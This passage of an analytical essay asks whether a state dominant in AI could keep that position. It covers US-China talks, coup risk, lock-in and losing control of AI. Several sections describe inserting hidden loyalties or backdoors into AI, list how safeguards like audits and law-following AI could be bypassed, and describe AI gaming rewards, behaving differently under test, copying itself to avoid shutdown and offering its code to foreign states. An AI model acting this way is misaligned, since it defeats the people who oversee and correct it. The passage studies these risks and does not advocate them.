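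Institutions have worked among allies, whereas nobody has built a treaty AI. But institutions depend on the winner still wanting to cooperate, while a reliable treaty AI would keep working even if the winner no longer did. A rival with nuclear weapons and a competitive AI programme can insist on both institutions and a treaty AI, but it will lose that leverage if it waits until its weapons and programme are gone.

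### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are now discussing AI risks, though not the terms of American dominance. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, which Berkowitz reported would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

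The channel might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. If American AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing it was not an attack. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end.

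Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details of what they would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply.

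Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. Bessent added that the understanding would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage.

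That competition continued throughout the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Trump has since said he wants to sell China only older chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he believes the United States is ahead. Chan's explanation fits Anthropic's view that a lead makes safety talks easier, but the talks have yet to produce a limit that either side can verify. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

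Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

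## Who inside the dominant state would control the AI?

A settlement with a dominant state is a settlement with the people who control its AI. An American president today shares power with Congress, the courts, the armed forces, the civil service and the companies that build AI, and he can do little if most of them refuse to cooperate. He might no longer need them if he had sole control of an AI strong enough to dominate the world. The same is true of a company executive.

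Truman's nuclear monopoly did not give him dictatorial power at home. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says a president could hardly become dictator by threatening to bomb American cities unless they voted for him. Superintelligence would be useful in domestic politics as well as in war. It could plan campaigns, find opponents' secrets, write propaganda and do the work of police and officials. Kokotajlo sees a real chance that the United States would stop being a democracy, and thinks this gives Americans a reason to want a deal with China to slow AI down.

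Dominance abroad also makes seizing power at home more tempting. Suppose a purely selfish plotter gains V if he succeeds and loses L, perhaps his freedom or his life, if he fails. He will try if his chance of success is above L/(V + L). If the prize and the penalty are equal, he needs better than even odds. If control of the country also brings control of the world, and he values that at nine times the penalty, any chance above 10% is enough.

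Coup plotters have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the city. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Robots under the plotters' control might have carried out the assault.

### When a ruler needs fewer people

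Selectorate theory explains why this matters even if nobody stages a coup. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the coalition may be half the voters, while a military dictator may need only a few dozen officers.

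The size of the coalition affects how a leader spends money. Suppose a government has $100 billion and could use it for public services worth $3,000 to every citizen. If the leader needs 50 million supporters, dividing the money among them would give each only $2,000, so the services are the better way to keep their support. If he needs one million, he can give each of them $100,000 and neglect everyone else. The break-even point is about 33 million supporters.

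A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate also tends to be loyal. If a dictator needs the support of 10,000 out of a million party members, a member of his coalition who helps a rival take over may have only a 1% chance of a place in the new one. The rival can promise a place, but nobody can make him keep that promise once he is in power.

AI that replaced soldiers, police and tax inspectors could shrink the coalition much further. Elections bind a president partly because soldiers and officials would stop obeying him if he lost and refused to leave. If AI did their work and obeyed him regardless, he could ignore the result. Workers would lose influence too. In the scenario *AI 2040*, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest. A government that raised its revenue from data centres could do without workers' taxes, as some rulers do with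 oil revenue, so a general strike would not worry it. This outcome is avoided in the scenario because advanced AI is spread among many companies and countries, and developers must publish the values they train into it.

Even an automated government would at first need some people, such as the engineers who maintain its AI and the guards at its data centres. An engineer who can secretly retrain the AI is much more dangerous to a ruler than one disloyal party member among thousands. The ruler would therefore be most vulnerable while AI did the enforcing but people still maintained and guarded it.

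The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is disputed. The political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many published effects of coalition size disappear when one properly controls for how democratic a country is. But the argument about automation depends only on a weaker premise, that rulers pay more attention to people who can remove them than to people who can't.

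### How a small group could take over

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three main dangers in the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The most visible is AI loyal to one leader. A president could order the armed forces to buy systems that obey him without exception, and present this as ordinary military discipline. As these systems took over more jobs, fewer people would remain who could refuse an illegal order. Each purchase might be lawful, so opponents would have no obvious moment to resist.

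An AI could also secretly serve one person while appearing to serve the public. Whoever trained it could give it a hidden loyalty, which it would act on only at the right moment. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a few compromised systems could pass the loyalty on to an entire AI workforce. Davidson and his co-authors think officials or foreign governments might do this, but they consider the leaders of AI projects the greatest danger, especially if they have already replaced their employees with AI loyal to themselves. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups" and suggest that a single engineer or a cyberattack could insert the necessary backdoor. Inserting one might be the best chance of recovery for a rival that had lost the race, since it would need only to capture the winner's AI, not to match it.

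The third danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems. AI companies already use new models internally before they release them. If progress were very fast, a few months' delay could leave everyone else with far weaker tools. If a company had enough computing power to run a million AI workers, a director could divert 1% of it and have 10,000 of them search for legal loopholes, plan a political strategy or break into government computers, without recruiting any employees.

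Automation would make plots easier to hide by reducing the number of people they need. If each participant independently had a 1% chance of exposing the plan, a plot that needed 500 people would stay secret less than 1% of the time, while one that needed ten would stay secret about 90% of the time. The AI systems might expose a plot, but not if the plotters had trained them to be loyal.

Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI far more capable and obedient than today's. Plotters with few human helpers would also have few people to check what their AI was doing, so they might hand power to an AI that pursued goals other than theirs. Their opponents would have AI too, unless the plotters had an exclusive lead. That exception matters most for a dominant state, because a country that has shut down every rival programme abroad may also have put the strongest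 AI under the control of a few people at home.

### Safeguards and their weak points

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments and companies adopt rules against using AI to seize power, build those rules into their AI systems, and let several independent bodies see what the systems can do and how people use them. The next table lists the main measures and the obvious ways around them.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | How it could fail |
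|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses illegal orders | An AI army or civil service loyal to one leader | The leader retrains it, changes the law or divides the plan into harmless-looking tasks |
| Outside audits of training | Hidden loyalties | Auditors lack reliable tests, or the plotter chooses the auditors |
| Access for Congress, courts and other companies | Exclusive use of the strongest AI | More people with access means more chances for theft |
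| Joint approval for changes to the AI | One person retraining it alone | The approvers collude, or an engineer bypasses them |

An AI that refuses illegal orders would be the closest substitute for the conscience of the Alpha unit. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars, proposes that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their users order them to break one. The paper calls an agent that would commit crimes for its user an "AI henchman". Because an AI lacks the fear of prison that makes a human henchman hesitate, its designers have to build the restraint in. The paper would give AI agents legal duties without granting them all the rights of a legal person.

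They think the restraint matters most for AI that works for the government. Officials have various immunities, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a former president can't face prosecution for using his core constitutional powers. When the law can't easily punish the person who gives an order, more depends on whether those who receive it will carry it out.

But an AI has to decide what the law is. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it, after the government had kept all the Communist deputies out of the chamber. An AI that accepted the vote as valid would have served the dictatorship, while one that rejected it would have overruled an act of parliament. Programmers could tell the AI to follow the courts, but courts take weeks or months to rule and a coup may take hours. Telling it to freeze in doubtful cases would favour whichever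 side gains from delay.

Armed forces would also dislike having lawful orders refused by mistake. If AI systems received 10,000 orders a day and wrongly refused one in a thousand, that would be ten refusals a day, perhaps during a war. Commanders would ask for an override, and whoever controlled it could use it in a coup. The override could require approval from several people outside the chain of command, but this would slow decisions.

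Outside auditors might find an override, but a well-hidden loyalty would be harder to detect. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments suggest that standard safety training may not remove it either. Auditors would have a better chance of finding it if they could inspect the whole training history instead of only testing the finished model. *AI 2040* proposes publishing that history, which would let anyone check it. A dominant state would be reluctant to do this because the records would also help foreign rivals catch up.

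All these measures are easier to introduce before anyone knows who would benefit from not having them, because at that point politicians and executives who might later be tempted to seize power still have reason to fear that a competitor will do it first.

### The government and the companies

The American government owned the first atomic bombs, but private companies are building the most advanced AI. If the companies keep control, the head of one of them could become more powerful than the president. If the government takes over, the president gains a technology that could free him from the limits Congress and the courts place on him.

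The number of projects may matter as much as who owns them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head of each AI project has a 1% chance per year of attempting to seize power. With one project, an attempt might succeed 80% of the time, so the yearly risk of a successful seizure is 0.8%. With five equally advanced companies, the chance that someone tries is about 4.9%, but the other four could help stop the attempt. If an attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, the yearly risk falls to about 0.5%. Above a success rate of about 16%, five companies would be more dangerous than one. Competition puts more people in a position to attempt a takeover, so supporters of several competing companies have to believe that it also makes each attempt much less likely to succeed.

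AI companies and the US government have already clashed over who sets limits on how AI is used. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. People worried about presidential power may welcome the refusal, while those more worried about corporate power may ask why a company should decide what an elected government can do. Both concerns are reasonable, and a law that gave all control to either side would leave one of them unaddressed.

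On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promised four layers of control:

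- technical controls, including monitoring of its models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, but there will be no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method.

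Outside auditors and board committees could make a hidden loyalty harder to install. But the technical controls concern models that act in ways their developers did not intend, such as by hacking into other systems, so they would not cover an AI that its developer intended to secretly serve the chief executive. The board committee may not be much of an obstacle either, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors.

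Even a board with full legal authority may lose a fight with an executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The employees were in effect his winning coalition, the group whose support he needed to stay in power. If AI did most of their work, a walkout would matter less, and the outcome might depend on whether the AI followed the executive or the board.

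The accord also does little to restrain the president. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and said that "the risk of not being first is high." Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, so all its named leaders come from the executive branch. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group answers to the president and his chief of staff.

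US intelligence agencies had wanted a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, which cites The Washington Post. They have the expertise to protect models from foreign spies, and a government needs to be able to evaluate AI to control the companies that make it. But they would also be valuable to a president who wanted to use AI against his opponents, so their work needs supervision from outside the executive branch.

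So far the Force has mainly planned studies. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The advisers could cover the danger of a coup under the last subject if they examine who controls a model as well as whether anyone does.

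On 3 December, members of the Force met the six companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then. These deadlines make the accord easier to judge, since outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor. The White House statement specifies no penalty for missing a deadline.

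### Would a seizure of power end the order?

A successful coup could leave the state's dominance intact. Octavian won Rome's civil wars in 30 BCE and ended the Republic in all but name, yet Rome continued to dominate the Mediterranean for centuries. A ruler who used a dominant state's AI to seize power would inherit the state's monitoring system, weapons and lead over other countries.

He might also remove the usual threat to dictators, which is a coup by insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik found that such coups removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. A ruler with an AI army has fewer insiders to fear, though how long his dictatorship could last also depends on who succeeds him.

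A failed coup can do more damage to a state's position abroad than a successful one. The 1991 coup plotters in Moscow wanted to save the Soviet Union, but their defeat fatally weakened its central government, and the country dissolved four months later. In a dominant state, rival factions might each control some of the AI and fight over the rest. Foreign governments could offer to help one side in return for their own freedom.

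Even a short conflict would give covert programmes time. If monitors normally have a 50% chance each year of finding a programme that needs 4.2 years to finish, one year without monitoring raises the programme's chance of staying hidden until then from 5% to 11%, and two years raise it to 22%.

Fear of a coup could also weaken the order without any fighting. Saddam Hussein divided his forces under rival commands to protect himself, which made them harder to coordinate in war. A ruler who didn't trust his own AI engineers might split the monitoring and military systems among people who watched one another. This would protect him at home but slow his response to a rival's AI programme. Allies that had accepted American leadership because they could lobby Congress and follow its debates would also have less reason to cooperate with him, so he would have to force more countries to accept monitoring.

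The safeguards that protect democracy can therefore make dominance less stable. In the example of the five companies, the yearly chance of a successful seizure falls from 0.8% to 0.5%, but the chance of a failed attempt rises from 0.2% to 4.4%, and any failed attempt could start a civil conflict. This assumes that executives try equally often whatever their chances. A selfish plotter with a 10% chance of success would hold back unless he valued the prize at more than nine times the penalty for failing. If the poor odds deterred nine out of ten attempts, the yearly chance of a failed attempt would fall to just under 0.5%, and of a successful one to 0.05%. But some people would accept those odds for dominance over the rest of the world.

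## Would the state's aims survive changes of leader?

A state can stay dominant but change how it uses its dominance. A new government might stop enforcing the ban on rival AI, break the settlement with other states, or give up control altogether. Such changes can happen in three ways. In a democracy, voters can replace the government every few years. An autocrat may rule for decades, until he dies or somebody removes him. And in any country, what people want changes over generations, even if the constitution stays the same.

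### Elected governments

The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 shows how quickly an elected government can undo its predecessor's promises. President Obama made the deal without the Senate's consent, because a treaty would have needed a two-thirds majority that he could not get. A few months earlier, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. European governments stayed in, but many European companies left Iran to avoid losing access to American banks and customers. When President Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would abandon it, and he could not give one.

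Treaties are only somewhat more secure. In 1972 the Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, by 88 votes to 2. President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking Congress, after giving the required six months' notice. In 2023 Congress passed a law requiring the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress before a president can leave NATO, but the law can't make a president defend an ally.

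Commitments also last longer if powerful people would lose by ending them. Few American companies had much at stake in the Iran deal, apart from Boeing, which lost aircraft orders. A settlement that let American companies sell AI services around the world would have more defenders in Washington. Other states could also insist on some benefits that a later president couldn't take back, such as data centres on their own soil.

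A change of the party in power doesn't always reverse policy. Nine US presidents, from Truman to George H. W. Bush, sought to contain the Soviet Union. They came from both parties and disagreed about methods, but they shared a powerful enemy. A dominant state would have no such enemy, so its voters might see less reason to keep paying for enforcement.

Even a small risk of reversal at each election adds up over a century. If each presidential election had a 10% chance of producing a government that abandoned the order, the order would have about a 7% chance of surviving the century's 25 elections. For a 90% chance of survival, the risk would have to fall to about 0.4% per election.

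Some reversals are temporary. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. But even a temporary lapse could do permanent damage to a ban on AI. If monitors find half of covert programmes each year, a programme that needs 4.2 years has a 5% chance of staying hidden until it is ready. If one government stopped monitoring for a four-year term, that chance would rise to about 87%.

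### Kings and their heirs

An autocrat faces no real elections, but his supporters know that he will die. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) describes two problems this creates. If he names no heir, his supporters have less reason to stay loyal as he ages, because he can't promise that anyone will reward them after his death. They may start preparing for the struggle over his replacement, or stage a coup before somebody else does. If he names an heir, that person gains followers and has a strong reason to want the autocrat gone.

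The economist Gordon Tullock thought that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, was a good compromise because everyone knows who comes next and a son is usually young enough to wait. To test this idea, Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with elective monarchy, in which the elite chose the king, usually from the royal family, and with agnatic seniority, in which the throne passed to the king's next brother. They counted a monarch as deposed if people in his own state murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

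| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age at accession | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| Depositions per 100 years of rule | 0.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

The last row is calculated from the second and third, and gives the hazard rate of deposition in percent per year. If these rates were constant, a kingdom would have about a 48% chance of going a century without a deposition under primogeniture, but only about 2% under election.

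Kokkonen and Sundell took account of parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of each state, since primogeniture might have been more common in kingdoms that were already stable. The hazard was still 63% lower under primogeniture than under election. Twelve states changed their system during the period, and the hazard was also about two-thirds lower under primogeniture in comparisons within the same state. However, the study counts a new succession law only if at least one heir took the throne under it and survived his first year. This leaves out laws that failed at once, and may make primogeniture look safer than it was.

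*Delivering Stability* also finds that monarchs succeeded by a brother were four to six times as likely to be deposed as those succeeded by a son. This fits the idea that an heir of similar age is dangerous, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who overthrows a king will often keep the king's son off the throne, so the deposition may be the reason a brother succeeded, not the result of having a brother as heir.

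*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, which covers 28 states over 800 years, handles the problem of cause and effect better. It uses the natural deaths of monarchs, which an approaching civil war does not usually cause. These deaths substantially raised the risk of civil war, but less so under primogeniture. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, a later study of 27 monarchies, also links primogeniture to longer-lasting dynasties.

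Stable succession may also have helped states survive. Of the 19 states in Kokkonen and Sundell's data that used primogeniture throughout, ten still existed in 1800 and foreign enemies had conquered only one. Most of the rest had joined other states through royal marriages and inheritance. All 11 states that never used primogeniture lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. But primogeniture seems to have made kings more vulnerable to foreign enemies for its first two or three centuries, perhaps because it put inexperienced rulers on the throne. A weak ruler would be less dangerous to a dominant state, since it would have no equal to exploit his mistakes.

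China reached stability in a different way. Wang (2018) compares more than 1,000 Chinese and European monarchs over the same eight centuries and finds that the Chinese ones stayed in power longer. Looser rules on marriage and inheritance meant they more reliably had sons to succeed them, which reduced palace coups, while the Church's rules left European kings with fewer heirs.

Rulers who are secure in power may still have successors who don't share their aims. General Francisco Franco supervised Prince Juan Carlos's education for years, named him as his successor in 1969, and expected him to continue the dictatorship. Franco died in 1975, and within three years Spain had held free elections and adopted a democratic constitution. Even under primogeniture, with an average reign of 21.6 years, a state would have four or five rulers a century, any of whom might want something different.

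One-party states have tried to solve the succession problem with rules. Deng Xiaoping introduced term limits and more collective leadership in China after the disorder of Mao's last years. Prospect points out that Xi Jinping has ended both. If China became the dominant state under a ruler without these limits, its plans for AI could depend on an unpredictable succession struggle after his death.

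AI might make secret succession plans more reliable. In 1723 China's Yongzheng Emperor wrote the name of his chosen heir on a document and had it sealed in a box, to be opened after his death. His officials could expect an orderly succession, but no prince could be sure enough of his position to gather a following. An autocrat could give his AI a similar secret instruction about whom to obey next. People would then have to trust the engineers who maintained the AI instead of the officials who opened the box.

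### Values across generations

A country can also reverse its aims without a change of regime. In the eighteenth century, British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than those of any other country. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire. The Royal Navy spent decades stopping other countries' slave ships. No stronger power forced Britain to do this. Campaigners changed public opinion, and enslaved people's revolts made slavery harder to defend.

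Such changes are too slow to threaten a government that plans a few years ahead, but they matter to an order meant to last for centuries. If each generation had a 5% chance of rejecting the order's central aim, the aim would have about a 13% chance of surviving a thousand years, or 40 generations. People might not want to prevent such changes, since a British government that had permanently fixed the values of 1750 would have preserved slavery.

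### Could AI preserve the founders' aims?

The best-known argument that AI could stop all three kinds of change appears in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define a feature of society as locked in once people who were really uncertain about its long-run future can narrow it to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. Governments may still change after a lock-in, as long as they stay within that narrower range. The philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a global hegemon that wants to make a constitution permanent.

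| Step | How it would work | What no present system provides |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the goals | An AGI understands the constitution and has its enforcement as its goal | A reliable way to confirm what goals an AI has |
| Correct errors | Operators store copies in many places and reload the original to check later versions | An AI that applies its instructions soundly for decades without human correction |
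| Enforce loyally | Military and police AI obey the constitution and stop anyone building disloyal systems | Machines that can replace soldiers and police throughout a country |
| Exclude rivals | The hegemon or a coalition controls all forces strong enough to overthrow it | Dominance over every other state |

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that advanced AI would allow such an institution to pursue its aims for at least millions of years if it were backed by most of the world's economic and military power. They assume that people can build AGI that reliably follows its instructions.

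The second step has the firmest basis, because computers already correct errors in stored data. Suppose each copy of the AI has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year, and the operators compare the copies once a year and replace any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the chance that most become corrupted in the same year is about one in 3,400. With five it is about one in 100,000, and with nine about one in 80 million. A human institution can't do this, because nobody can restore an official to the opinions he held on his first day.

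But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If all nine contain the same flaw from training, comparing them will not reveal it. A 0.1% annual chance of such a shared failure would keep the total annual risk at or above 0.1%, however many copies the operators kept. Copying preserves whatever goals the AI had at the start, including any mistakes in them.

MacAskill describes other ways AI could prevent a change of aims. Medicine might greatly extend a ruler's life, or an AGI might imitate him closely enough to rule in his place. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler might also alter his own mind so that he could never change certain beliefs. Most new minds would probably be AIs, and their designers could choose their values, so a dictator could have subjects designed to support him and would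 hardly need to watch them.

These technologies don't have to exist when the ruler first takes power. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. Whether the government lasts for ever depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls from one stage to the next. If the risk is 10% in the first stage, 5% in the second, and keeps halving after that, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and is certain to lose power eventually.

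### Totalitarianism without an outside world

In a draft of his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" that Econlib (2005) quotes, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. Mao's system changed because his successors wanted something else. Caplan argues that totalitarianism might last indefinitely if future rulers could avoid both outcomes.

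Caplan considers succession the key to whether a regime lasts. A regime needs new leaders who believe in it, but while freer countries exist, it can't keep those people from seeing how others live. In September 1989 Boris Yeltsin, then a member of the Soviet parliament, visited a supermarket in Houston, and he later wrote that the full shelves had made him despair for the Soviet people. Less than two years later, he was elected president of Russia. A world government would remove such comparisons, so Caplan warns against creating one as a way to prevent other catastrophes.

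A totalitarian regime that dominated AI would no longer face military danger from other countries, but it might still compare badly with them. Other countries might still govern themselves in matters that the dominant state did not consider vital, and some might be freer or happier. A ruler worried about his successors' beliefs would then have a reason to interfere in those countries, even if they followed every rule about AI.

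Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand years (Econlib, 2008). 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Nobody can check either number against experience, and both come with warnings about their uncertainty.

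### Interpretation, surprise and revision

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The idea has improved since then, but three objections remain.

Instructions need interpretation, even when their wording stays the same. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equal protection allowed racial segregation. In 1954 it held that the same words forbade segregated public schools. MacAskill's answer is to keep the original AGI and consult it, as judges might consult James Madison and Alexander Hamilton if they were still alive. But in 1791, less than four years after both men helped write the Constitution, Madison argued that it gave Congress no power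 to create a national bank, while Hamilton argued that it did. In 1816, as president, Madison signed a law creating one, partly because the country had long accepted the first bank.

An AGI could at least give consistent answers, unlike Madison and Hamilton. But a reloaded copy of the original AGI would know nothing of what had happened since its creation, so somebody would have to brief it. Whoever chose the facts could influence the ruling without altering the AI itself. To avoid this, the AGI would have to gather its own information, and it might then change its views as Madison did.

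Circumstances can also change in ways the founders' instructions don't cover. Suppose the founders ban foreign AI programmes, and scientists later develop brain implants that make people far more intelligent. The founders may never have considered whether the ban should cover implants. An AGI that read the ban strictly would ignore a possible threat to the order, while one that read it flexibly would have to invent a policy on the founders' behalf. Forethought expects such surprises to become rarer as society approaches the limits of technology. But it also expects AI to bring many inventions within years or decades, so the instructions would be hardest to apply soon after the founders wrote them.

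Finally, the people in charge may decide not to lock in their values, or may later reverse that decision if they do. MacAskill accepts that a dictator could give up power or reconsider his values. He thinks this is less likely than in an open society, because a dictator never has to listen to his critics. He also expects people who seize that much power to be unusually cruel and selfish. Elected leaders might be more willing to leave future decisions open, but they could be tempted to lock in their own values before an opponent won office and did the same.

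A government could also use AI to protect a procedure instead of a policy. An AGI that enforced the current American constitution would make sure that the country held a presidential election every four years and that a defeated president left office. Any of those elections could bring in a president who didn't want the United States to dominate the world.

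## Would the AI systems that enforce the order stay under control?

AI inspectors, soldiers and judges can make a state's dominance last only if they do what the state wants. If they stop doing so, its dominance ends even if no other state has grown stronger.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, argues that a race to superintelligence adds the danger of losing control of the AI to the older dangers of defeat and war. A decisive lead would put one state at the top of a hierarchy of states. But if that state lost control of its superintelligence, the AI might become the "hierarch" instead.

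### How a winner could lose control

Developers train AI by rewarding results that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Training also rewards what a system does, whatever its reason. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour, and the differences may appear only in situations that training didn't cover. Testing may not reveal them either, because leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

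An AI could be dangerous without being hostile or conscious, because gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the neorealist theory of international relations, in which states seek power whatever else they want. A dominant state would add to the problem by training its AI in surveillance, hacking and the use of force, the same skills the AI would need to resist the state.

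Switching off a superintelligence might not work, since it could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. It could also send its code to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world. Governments under another state's ban on AI would be unusually receptive to this offer. Officials who became suspicious of the AI would want to shut it down quickly, and an AI that expected this would have reason to act first.

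Nobody knows how likely any of this is. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is large.

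### Why racing makes it worse

Safe AI takes longer to develop than unsafe AI, so a race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and people away from it. Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to share what they learn.

An invented example shows how two governments could both take risks that neither wants. Each values winning at 1, living under the other's dominance at 0.3, and a world where AI escapes control at 0. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI. A government that cuts corners against a careful rival wins 80% of the time, but its AI has a 20% chance of escaping. If both cut corners, their chances of winning are even again, but the risk of escape is 20%.

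| Expected value for one government | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| It cuts corners | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Each government does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.52 instead of 0.62, and the risk of losing control quadruples. But if each valued life under the other's dominance at 0.8, it would do better to stay careful as long as its rival did. A settlement that made defeat tolerable could therefore reduce the risk of losing control as well as the risk of war.

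More developers also mean more chances for a mistake. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them did. This is an argument for dominance, because if one state had stopped all other projects, only its judgement would have to be right. But that state would have no outsiders to point out its errors.

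Aschenbrenner makes a related argument for racing, which is that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and would then have to want to use its lead that way. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals its developers intend. They also doubt that China is racing yet, and fear that American talk of a race could start one.

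A state that achieved dominance could still lose control of its AI systems. An AI that begins with the right goals may not keep them, and years of good behaviour could make officials complacent. Rendall and colleagues see the same complacency about nuclear deterrence, which governments treat as permanent because it hasn't failed so far.

### Agents that exceeded their limits

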